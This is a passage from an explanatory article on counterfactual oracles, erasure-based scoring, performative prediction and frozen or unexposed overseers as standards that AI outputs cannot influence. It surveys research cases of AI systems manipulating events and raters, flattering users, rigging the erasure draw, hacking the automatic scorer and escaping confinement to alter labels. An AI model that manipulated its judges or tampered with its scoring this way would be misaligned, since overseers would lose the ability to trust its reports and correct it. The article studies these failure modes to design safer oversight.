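# Counterfactual oracles and frozen overseers as benchmarks for scoring AI outputs

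## How an AI output can change the standard it is judged by

Developers train and test AI systems by scoring their outputs. They usually score a forecast by waiting until the true figure is known, then using a formula to measure how far the forecast was from it. For advice, essays and computer programs, the score usually comes from an overseer, which is the person, group or model that judges the output. For example, a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot replies is an overseer. Training then adjusts the system towards the kinds of output that scored well.

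The standard often changes while an output is being measured against it, though both arrangements assume that it stays fixed. People act on forecasts, and advice influences the people who rate it. An output can therefore earn a higher score, without being a better answer, by changing the event it describes or the person who judges it. If outputs that shift the standard score higher, training will favour them, whether or not anything in the system represents the shift as a goal.

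Researchers have proposed several ways to score AI outputs against a standard that the outputs could not have influenced. Considering the two kinds of influence separately makes the purpose of these proposals clearer.

### Changing the event

The simplest case involves an oracle, an AI system that acts only by answering questions, such as a program that estimates a company's profit. Even so, an oracle can affect events, because people read its answers and act on them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The forecast was accurate, but it might have been wrong if nobody had heard it. A prediction that comes true because people read it and act on it is called self-confirming. Acting on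 a prediction can also make it wrong, as when traders learn next week's predicted share price and their trades move the price away from it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate the effect with an invented market. A company earns profit *u* if nobody hears a forecast. If the public hears a forecast *p*, investors and consumers respond, and the company earns 0.7*u* + 0.6*p*. If *u* is 6, a public forecast of 6 is wrong, because the company then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 comes exactly true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), though nothing about the company justified that figure beforehand.

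A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was, so smaller is better. Under squared loss, a forecast of 6 against an outcome of 7.8 has a loss of 1.8², or 3.24, while the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 has a loss of 0. The oracle can approach 10.5 over many episodes without searching for it. An episode is one complete round of question, answer and score, such as a Monday forecast of Friday's share price that is scored on Friday. If the oracle merely repeats the last profit it saw, its forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5.

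A standard safeguard against misreporting by forecasters is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports their true expectation. For example, under negative squared loss, a forecaster who thinks profits of 4 and 8 are equally likely does best by reporting 6. But this guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In the invented market, the report changes the expected profit, and 10.5 is the only report that matches the expectation it produces. Reporting 10.5 is therefore honest by the scoring rule's standard, but it also manipulates the company's profit.

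Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, discusses the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. For a single number, this can be shown by plotting the outcome against the forecast. If the curve is unbroken and both quantities stay within the same bounds, it must somewhere meet the line on which outcome equals forecast.

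The subject is now called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data the model has to predict. Perdomo shows that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes, even where the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, provided the forecaster may randomise. He also proves that such forecasts can be worthless. In the extreme case where whatever probability of bankruptcy the oracle announces becomes the true probability, an announcement of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of such companies fail. Yet its expected squared loss is 0.25, the worst available, while announcing 0% or 100% is just as well calibrated and has no loss.

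So in that world, a system scored on squared loss does best by making companies certain to fail or certain to survive, and it earns the same score either way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the general worry that scoring an oracle on accuracy rewards answers that make the world more predictable, regardless of their other effects.

Auditors' warnings offer a way to measure the effect outside invented markets. American public companies must disclose an auditor's warning that they may not survive the coming year, and lenders may respond by cutting credit. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, studied 20,773 yearly company records from 2000 to 2014. A bankruptcy filing followed within the year in 282 of the 1,535 records with a warning, about 18%, and in a little over 1% of the rest. Most of that gap could exist because auditors are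 good at their job and see documents outsiders don't. The estimated effect of the warnings themselves depends heavily on how much private information auditors are assumed to have. When the researchers assumed very little, they estimated that warnings multiplied the risk of bankruptcy by 111 on average. When they assumed a good deal more, the estimate fell to about 4, and to 1.5 in one lopsided variant.

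Papakostas and colleagues read this as evidence for a real effect. It is fair evidence, but their model assumes that a warning never saves a company, so it could not have produced a ratio below one. The size of the effect remains very uncertain. Anyone who scores a forecast that people have read faces the same problem of separating foresight from influence.

### Changing the judge

When an overseer scores an AI's output, the output can change the standard the overseer applies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and content, and when she rates the assistant she approves of a result that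 would have appalled her when she made the request.

In a second example from the same paper, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories produces a positive total from the third step onwards. Every rating is sincere, and the total rises because the first theory changed how Bob rates the later ones.

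Many chatbots learn from human feedback. Roughly, people compare replies, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters judge a reply after reading it, so a reply can win their preference by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides experimental support for the effect of flattery. Participants who used a flattering model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher than participants who used a non-flattering one, and reported 6 to 8% more trust in its performance.

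That result shows that flattery scores well. It doesn't show the stronger claim that flattery changes what people want from an adviser, which takes longer to test. A study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, comes closer to showing this. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot groups discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day for three weeks. People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70.

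The effects are small, but people seem to have changed their standard and begun judging human company against a more agreeable alternative. In another of the team's experiments, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the flattering one. Taken alone, that choice could reflect a preference they already had.

### Three standards out of reach

One response is to judge answers by unread outcomes, the results of episodes in which a random event, called erasure, hid the system's answer from everyone except an automatic scorer. Investors can't pull their money out because of a bankruptcy forecast they haven't seen, so whether the company goes bankrupt is a fair test of the forecast.

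Another benchmark is a frozen overseer, a judge whose standards are fixed as of a reference date, such as a model fitted to a user's January ratings and never updated. Even if six months of flattery change the user's standards, the January ratings stay the same.

The remaining candidate is the unexposed overseer, which is the overseer as they would be now if they had never seen the system's outputs, including any changes of mind they would have had for other reasons. Once the real overseer has used the system, nobody can interview the unexposed one, so a scheme must estimate their views, perhaps from similar people who never used the system.

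Carroll and colleagues formalize both overseers. One applies the person's initial evaluations throughout, which risks locking in old mistakes. The other applies the evaluations the person would have had if the AI had done nothing.

The frozen and the unexposed overseer disagree whenever standards change for reasons other than the output being judged, and there is good evidence that standards do change this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of votes calling both replies bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start.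 Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is progress in AI generally, which raised people's expectations of any model.

A judge frozen in May 2023 would thus have kept accepting replies that the public had started to reject. A voter who had not seen one particular model would still have grown stricter along with everyone else. Comparisons were more stable than verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A stored model of one person's views can also become less accurate over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes models fitted to individual participants' answers in one session and tested on later sessions. For one group of participants, the models' errors grew over time in three of four settings.

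### Independence from this output and from earlier ones

The claim that a system "cannot influence" its standard is ambiguous about which outputs it covers. It may mean that the output now being scored cannot change the standard, or only that earlier outputs have not changed it.

A newly recruited rater who has never used the system has not been influenced by its past outputs, but the answer she is scoring influences her as she reads it, before she gives the score. The opposite is true of a hidden bankruptcy forecast. It cannot affect the company, but a forecast that people read last month may already have made the company lose its credit, and the hidden forecast is scored against the resulting outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a related leak that occurs if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, because the outcome then no longer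 shows what would have happened without advice.

The same test applies to an overseer's verdict. If the overseer forms a view of the question without reading the answer, and the score measures agreement with that view, the answer cannot change the standard it is judged by. If the overseer has to read the answer to rate it, freezing fixes only the state in which they start reading, so the answer can still sway them. For comparison, the table includes the exposed overseer, the actual person whose views earlier outputs may have changed.

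| Standard | Independent of the output now being scored? | Independent of the system's earlier outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Unread outcomes | Yes, since nobody reads it | No; answers that people read earlier may have shaped events |
| Frozen overseer | Only if the verdict does not depend on reading the answer | Yes for outputs after the reference date, no for any the judge met before it |
| Unexposed overseer | Only if the verdict does not depend on reading the answer | Yes by definition, as far as the estimate of their views is right |
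| Exposed overseer | No, if they read before they rate | No |

Which gap matters more depends partly on how far ahead training rewards the system. A system rewarded only for the current episode gains nothing by making next month's judge more lenient, but one rewarded for a year's total does gain, as with Bob. Short horizons do not prevent influence within the episode. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's rating immediately and reduces trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it and a more far-sighted one may not.

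Three questions about these standards remain. How much of the incentive to manipulate do they remove? What are their drawbacks, given that an unread answer is no help to anyone and a frozen overseer's judgments become outdated? Does "what the overseer would have said" have a definite answer when the overseer has already seen the system's output?

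## The counterfactual oracle and its reward rule

An oracle that shut down before anyone could read its answers would gain nothing by manipulating readers, but it would also be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who invented the market described earlier, propose a usable alternative, the counterfactual oracle. People read nearly all of its answers, but a small random share go only to an automatic scorer, and only those can earn a reward. The oracle therefore scores best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer.

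Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for a worst case. They model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises its reward, and suppose that at least one possible answer would get it released from confinement, which would bring the highest reward available. An ordinary oracle of this kind would always give that answer. They argue that nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and that a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones.

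### One episode

Someone asks the oracle for the value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter. The question must be precise enough for a program to look up the true figure later. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, and a random draw then determines how the episode ends.

- In a read episode, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do people see the answer.
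- In an unread episode, erasure hides the answer from everyone. A program waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In an episode where people read the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and stops before anyone sees it, so nothing readers do can change the reward.

As a formula, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where *E* is the erasure event, I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for such rules. Take any smooth function *g* that curves upwards everywhere, write g′(o) for its slope at *o*, and let

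S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

On a graph, the score is the height at *F* of the straight line that touches the curve *g* at *o*. If the oracle expects *F* to be *m* on average, its expected score is the height of that line at *m*. Because *g* curves upward, the line lies below it everywhere except at *o*, so the expected score is less than g(m) unless *o* equals *m*. The oracle therefore does best by reporting *m*.

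The simplest choice is g(o) = o². Its slope is 2o, so the score is o² + 2o(F − o), which simplifies to 2oF − o². Subtracting F² gives −(F − o)², the negative squared loss. An answer that nobody reads cannot affect F², so the two versions have the same best answer. If profits of 4 and 8 are equally likely, an answer of 6 earns 36 on average under 2oF − o², while 5 earns 35 and 8 earns 32.

Now bring erasure back in. If erasure happens with probability *q*, the expected reward for answering *o* is

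q × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − q) × 0

where E[…] means an average and the bar means "given that". Read episodes add nothing, whatever the answer. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of *F* given that erasure happens. Since nobody reads *o* in those episodes, E(F | E, o) is the same for every *o*, and the forecast cannot make itself true. The probability *q* multiplies the whole expression and so doesn't change the best answer. An oracle with one erasure in a thousand episodes has the same target as an oracle with one in two, though it gets a useful score far less often.

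The derivation needs two conditions. The answer must not influence the random draw, and once erasure has happened the answer must not influence *F*. The invented market shows why the second condition matters. Suppose someone scores the oracle on forecasts that the public has read, for a company that would have earned 6. Its profit is then 4.2 + 0.6*o*. The two rules are interchangeable for unread answers, but here they reward very different forecasts. Under −(*F* − *o*)², the best forecast is the self-confirming 10.5. Under 2*oF* − *o*², the score is 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which rises with *o*, so the best forecast is the largest number the oracle can print.

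Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the same reward to several questions within one episode by adding up the scores. They also show how to use it to ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability, which requires *g* to rise as well as curve upwards. With g(o) = o², the oracle earns 0.25 on average if it names an outcome that has a 50% chance and reports that probability correctly, and 0.09 if it does the same for a 30% outcome, so it does best by naming the likelier one.

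### Erasure as a way of choosing training examples

Armstrong had suggested an earlier form of the idea in *an oracle standard trick*, where a random process on the output channel makes an oracle act as if it believed its message would never be read. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar idea while working on a different problem, how to supervise machines that make decisions faster than people can check them. He had a grant-funded project on it, called "Counterfactual Human Oversight", by September 2016, when the Future of Life Institute published *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016).

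Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a page from Christiano's writings on AI control, starts from three familiar arrangements, in which a machine acts alone, acts on a person's instructions, or acts while a person watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin biased to land heads about once in 100,000 flips. Only on heads does it consult a person, who studies the case and gives a verdict. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the verdict the person would give on heads and acts on that prediction.

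A system making a million decisions a day would send its overseer about ten of them. The overseer could then spend hours on a decision that took the machine a second. Christiano thinks a good prediction of such a careful verdict may be better than a hurried verdict from a real person. He acknowledges that the system can predict wrongly and do something its overseer would have forbidden.

Christiano's coin and erasure both randomly select a few episodes in which somebody or something records the right answer without being influenced by the system's answer, although heads brings a person in and erasure shuts people out. In Christiano's case the right answer is an overseer's verdict, so the method isn't limited to facts such as profits, but the overseer must reach the verdict before seeing the prediction.

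Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* connects this to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on examples labelled with the right answers, then release it. This approach fails if the world changes afterwards, or if the examples share some quirk that real cases lack. Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling a random sample of the real cases, choosing each one only after the system has dealt with it. If the system cannot predict the choice, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that does well on them must also do well in general. He expects this to be more than most applications need.

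The guarantee depends on the sample being random. In Kumar's article, Christiano describes a method that uses reviewers' time better by having them review the decisions that would teach the system most, such as a phone interrupting a call for the first time. But the reviewed cases are then no longer a random sample.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, brings the two proposals together in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He points out that erasure just means the current episode has become a training example. The system learns by comparing its answers with labels it has no influence on, and it keeps learning from randomly selected episodes after release. In these terms, the design is close to existing practice. Dai doubts that it is enough to make an oracle safe, for reasons the next section explains.

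Christiano later asked whether the design needed a reward function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) explains that it doesn't, because a system that predicts the next item in a sequence can serve the same purpose. Developers insert a special symbol into the sequence whenever an erasure happens, and always ask the system what would come next if the symbol appeared now. They can also ask for a prediction without the symbol. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much reading the forecast would change events.

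### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward on 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads a forecast, the first company earns 25, the next earns 24, and so on down to 0. As before, a published forecast *p* changes a profit of *u* to 0.7*u* + 0.6*p*.

Their oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a row of 26 numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the company in question, and its output was a profit forecast. The network learned only from unread episodes. Since the input only identifies the company, the task amounts to memorising one number for each of the 26 companies.

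They then plotted two mean squared errors against the number of unread episodes. The error relative to unread profits went to zero, but the error relative to profits after the public had read the forecast did not. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, which is correct in unread episodes and 1.8 too low in read ones.

The level at which the public error settles follows from the profit rule. A fully trained oracle forecasts the unread profit *u*, but the company then earns 1.3*u*, so the forecast is wrong by 0.3*u* and the squared error is 0.09*u*². Across unread profits from 0 to 25, the average of *u*² is 5,525 ÷ 26, or 212.5, so the mean squared error levels off at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. That corresponds to a typical miss of 4.4, compared with an average unread profit of 12.5. Further training doesn't reduce this error, because the network was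 trained to forecast the unread profit and already does so.

The network's public forecasts improved even though it never trained on a public result. A network that answered 0 for every company would have a mean squared error of 212.5 in unread episodes and about 104 in read ones. The trained network's error in read episodes was 19, roughly four-fifths lower.

The experiment confirms that the reward favors the answer that is accurate when nobody reads it. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because a network this simple, which learned 26 numbers, could not plan to influence anyone.

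### Erasure inside the oracle's model

Every real erasure deprives someone of an answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids this by moving erasure into the oracle's calculations. His oracle learns a model of the real world from its observations, then makes an altered copy in which people see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. It calculates which answer would score best in the altered copy and displays that answer in the real world, so people can read every answer.

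Holtman recognises that the oracle has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, which is difficult because its records contain no blank screens. He regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration, in which the system tries something to find out what follows.

The invented market shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the public has read many different forecasts for the company with an unread profit of 6, and its recorded profit is always 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. A system that treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero would predict 4.2 instead of 6. Further public forecasts for that company would never reveal the mistake.

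Holtman suggests filling the gap with occasions, often available in the records, when people received an answer to another question and that answer told them nothing about the present one. In the market, these would be the days when the oracle discussed another company and this one earned its usual 6. This works well if the questions really are unrelated, but it would work poorly for two rival banks, because a forecast about one affects customers of the other.

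### Forecasts that remain true after publication

The unread answer of 6 would be wrong if people read it, while 10.5 would be right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of the property that 10.5 has. A predictive model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

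Retraining can also lead from a worse model to a stable one. In the market, an oracle that repeats the last profit it saw starts 4.5 below the stable forecast. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.6, so it shrinks to 2.7 and then to 1.62. If the public reacted twice as strongly, the multiplier would be 1.2 and the forecasts would move further away each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

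Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss after accounting for its influence on the data. In the market, a forecast of 10.5 is both stable and optimal, since its loss is zero. They use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast isn't always optimal when the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

Their coin has a bias of its own, μ, and leans further in whatever direction the forecast points, with a strength ε. Suppose both are 0.2. The coin then lands heads 70% of the time if nobody reads a forecast, and publishing a forecast above 50% adds a fifth of the excess. The forecast that describes the unread coin lies μ above one half. In their formulas, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) above one half and the optimal forecast μ/(1 − 2ε). With the chosen numbers, this gives:

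| Published forecast | What it is | Chance of heads after publication | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | The unread answer | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | The stable forecast | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | The optimal forecast | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. It still has the lowest loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Scoring an oracle on published forecasts would therefore reward it for exaggerating.

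Perdomo and colleagues also note that when the data don't depend on the model, the stable forecast, the optimal forecast and the ordinary best forecast are the same. Erasure creates this condition, so unread episodes have only one best answer, and an ordinary scoring rule is enough to reward it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that a cleverer scoring rule mostly can't get the same result from forecasts that people do read. They call a forecast honest, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. They prove that for any scoring rule under which a forecaster with no influence does best only by reporting its true beliefs, there are situations with a single fixed point where the forecaster scores better by reporting something else. This happens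 even if the world reacts only weakly to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, if the best-scoring report falls short of complete certainty, it is almost never a fixed point.

They do show that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecast's influence on events is limited. They prove that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a standard quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

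In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected squared loss of 0.09, so the score does not favor the calm outcome between them. Across the whole curve, the score favors predicting a run. The forecast with the lowest expected loss, 0.054, is 100%, after which a run follows with a probability of 94.6%. The best forecast at the calm end, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078.

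An oracle that minimised squared loss on published forecasts would forecast a bank run with 100% probability, which would make a run almost certain. Rewarding only fixed points would rule out the 100% forecast but still allow a 90% one. Under erasure, the oracle would report the chance of a run on a day when the newspaper prints no forecast, so it would gain nothing by frightening depositors.

Much of the later research has different aims. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have much higher losses than optimal ones, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* adds that the stable model is a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. Looking for the optimum makes sense for a company that only wants low losses, but it is a problem for anyone worried about manipulation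 because it rewards the influence that erasure is meant to make useless.

### Which questions the unread answer serves

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might learn to predict the world as it will actually unfold, the world as it would be without the prediction, or even a world in which another oracle answers in its place. Training on episodes where nobody reads the answer favours the second of these, but some readers need a different prediction, depending on what they plan to do with it.

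A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient usually wants to know what would happen without treatment. For example, a hospital might treat anyone whose forecast risk of a stroke is above 20%, when its patients have a 30% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. Any forecast above 20% then leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%, while any other forecast leads to no treatment and a true risk of 30%, so no forecast can match the risk that follows from it. The doctor needs the 30% forecast, even though it will look wrong after treatment lowers the risk to 10%.

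Erasure gives that figure only if patients go untreated whenever the forecast is hidden. But doctors without a forecast still use their own judgement. If they treat half of these patients anyway, the unread answer is 20%, which is the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without treatment. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if patients actually receive it when an erasure happens. Using erasure in medicine therefore means deciding what happens to patients in unread episodes. Hospitals already face this problem when they keep a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom they don't use a predictive system.

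By contrast, an investor who plans to buy shares after a forecast comes out needs to know the profit or price after publication. The unread answer of 6 would mislead her, because the company will earn 7.8. She could correct it if she knew how the public responds, but publishing the corrected figure would move the profit again, to 8.88. If she is the only reader and trades too little to affect the company, 6 is the right answer for her, because the unread answer is wrong only to the extent that reading it changes the outcome.

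Some questions have the same answer whether or not anyone reads it. Suppose she asks which of the 26 companies will earn most. If nobody reads the answer, the first company earns most, with a profit of 25. Publishing that forecast raises its profit to 32.5, and it still earns most. For oracles whose answers people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions like this, where answering doesn't change which answer is best. They warn against questions where an oracle can make an unlikely answer come true by giving it. The company question carries some of that risk for an oracle scored on public results. If the oracle named the second company and forecast a profit of 24, that company would earn 31.2 and overtake the first company's 25.

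Scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads works especially well for warnings. Holtman observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acts on them. For example, a list of bridges likely to fail next winter should describe what happens if nobody repairs them. If the list were scored after the repairs, the oracle would be penalised for predicting failures that the repairs prevented.

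The unread answer is harder to interpret when people depend on the oracle. A commenter on *an oracle standard trick* objected that such an oracle predicts what happens when a trusted source of forecasts suddenly stops providing them, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. If companies and traders normally plan around its forecasts, an erasure could disturb the market, and the oracle would correctly predict that disturbance. Hiding one answer among thousands should cause less disruption than withholding every answer for a day, but a company missing its usual forecast this quarter may still behave quite differently from one that never had a forecast.

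## Whether scoring unread answers removes the motive to manipulate

Erasure makes the accurate answer the best-scoring one. But it may still leave an oracle with a reason to manipulate people, because the derivation assumes a lot about the random draw, the scorer and the oracle.

Everitt and colleagues make the core of the safety argument with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, one kind of node marks the system's decision, and another marks its reward. They first delete the arrows from observations that don't help the system decide. They then prove that the system can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of the remaining arrows leads from that thing to the reward.

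An ordinary oracle has both a motive and a means to influence events, because its reward depends on what happens in the world and people read its answers. A counterfactual oracle never has both in the same episode. When people read its answer, its reward is always zero, so it gains no reward by influencing events. When no one reads its answer, its reward still depends on events, but the answer cannot affect them.

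*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same design as a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the copy in which people read it, but only the other copy affects the reward.

Every arrow missing from such a diagram is an assumption about the real system, and the diagrams also assume that the system acts to maximise the reward drawn in them. Written out in full, the safety argument has five premises:

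1. The oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw that decides whether people read its answer.
2. In an unread episode, nothing that the answer causes reaches the outcome or the scorer.
3. The oracle aims only at its score for the current episode.
4. Training produces a system with that aim.
5. An accurate answer does no harm when people read it.

The last premise goes beyond motive, since an oracle with no reason to manipulate anyone could still print something dangerous.

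### A draw the oracle can neither predict nor influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a bet on a coin to explain why an agent ignores an event in which its reward is fixed. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does. It will then bet on tails at any odds, exactly as if it were certain of tails, because the bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails. Likewise, an oracle that earns zero in every episode where its answer is read will answer as if nobody will ever read it.

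The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does, at any stage, changes the event's probability. They illustrate rigging with a robot that gives adults wristbands at the door of a concert venue and serves drinks later. The robot gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each one it serves to someone without. It also loses a point whenever it asks to see identification. Humans check 1% of attendees, and the robot loses a point if they find that it got the wristband wrong.

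If an attendee looks under age and has a two-thirds chance of being so, refusing the wristband is worth nothing on average. Giving it is worth about 0.99, because the robot can then serve a drink. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

An oracle that could influence erasure would be choosing between a score of zero if people read its answer and its expected score if the answer is erased. When profits of 4 and 8 are equally likely, the best answer has an expected score of −4 under negative squared loss, so the oracle would gain by making sure that people read it. Under the version 2*oF* − *o*², where *o* is the answer and *F* is the actual profit, the same answer has a positive expected score, so the oracle would gain by staying unread. Everitt and colleagues instead give a score of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An oracle would then prefer to be read only on questions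 it was more likely than not to get wrong.

An oracle could tamper with the draw by simple means. For example, if an automatic rule exempted emergency warnings from erasure, an oracle scored on squared loss could avoid the penalty by labelling its forecasts as emergencies. A designer can remove this incentive by adding a constant large enough to keep the expected score positive. The best answer stays the same, but an oracle that could tamper with the draw would then do so to hide its answers. This seems less dangerous, though a draw that the oracle cannot influence is better than either.

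A separate problem arises if the oracle can predict which answers will go unread. It could then earn full marks by answering those accurately, and training would put no pressure on the rest. A careless design might make this prediction easy. The scorer needs a true figure to look up, so developers might allow erasure only for questions that have one, and the oracle could then infer that its answer to any other question will be read.

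If every question is eligible for the draw, and the draw happens only after the oracle has answered, as Christiano recommends on Arbital, the oracle has nothing from which to detect whether its answer will be scored unread. This precaution matters more as systems improve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can now detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

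A late and well-protected draw therefore makes the first premise reasonably safe. It guarantees that scored and unscored questions match on average, but it doesn't protect against the first appearance of a rare answer. If one episode in a thousand ends in erasure, a message that could persuade its reader to do something disastrous has a 99.9% chance of being read the first time the oracle produces it.

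### An outcome and a scorer the answer cannot reach

Hiding an answer doesn't stop people from asking again, and asking again causes the same leak as asking a second oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people who want an answer will probably rephrase the question and retry. Recognising every paraphrase is much harder than forbidding exact repeats.

The scorer is the other weak point. Armstrong and O'Rourke say their design works as long as the automatic scorer is not vulnerable to manipulation. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought this was a big assumption. Commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, he pointed out that a physical machine computes the score and that the oracle's output could affect this machine. He argued that a plan to make the machine very hard to hack has the same weakness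 as any plan to lock a hostile system in a box.

Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a well-chosen sequence of moves made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent playing for points could use such a sequence to rewrite its own score.

Dai replied to Turner that the scorer could be very simple. It would hold the answer in memory with minimal processing, then measure how far the answer was from a label that somebody produced independently. He granted that a hack might still be possible, but asked whether the risk wasn't much smaller than when the training signal comes after people have seen the answer.

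The reply is convincing when the answer is a single number, because the scorer only has to subtract it from the true value and square the difference. It is less convincing for long text, because no equally simple formula measures whether an essay is right. Erasing the answer also removes a safeguard, since no person looks at it before the scorer handles it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a version that hides the prediction only until the question resolves. Auditors could then read the prediction after scoring, when doing so can no longer affect that episode's result.

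Christiano thought that Turner's worry should instead be about the kind of system that training produces. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes a model's parameters in small steps that would have reduced its loss on the examples just scored, and Christiano argued that this process won't optimise for hacking the scorer. An oracle that gave itself a perfect score would escape further correction, but so would one that tampered with its training in any other way.

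Dai then tried to specify the system developers should hope for. One trained model might minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, while another might minimise whatever number the scorer reports. The two behave identically until they get a chance to hack the scorer, so developers cannot tell them apart by their scores.

Dai later decided that even the model that minimises the true distance could be dangerous. If it found a way out of its confinement, it could forecast a profit of 6 and then reduce the distance to zero by getting the company's accounts changed to read 6. A safe model would minimise the distance while ignoring any influence it had over the label. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

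### An aim that ends with the episode

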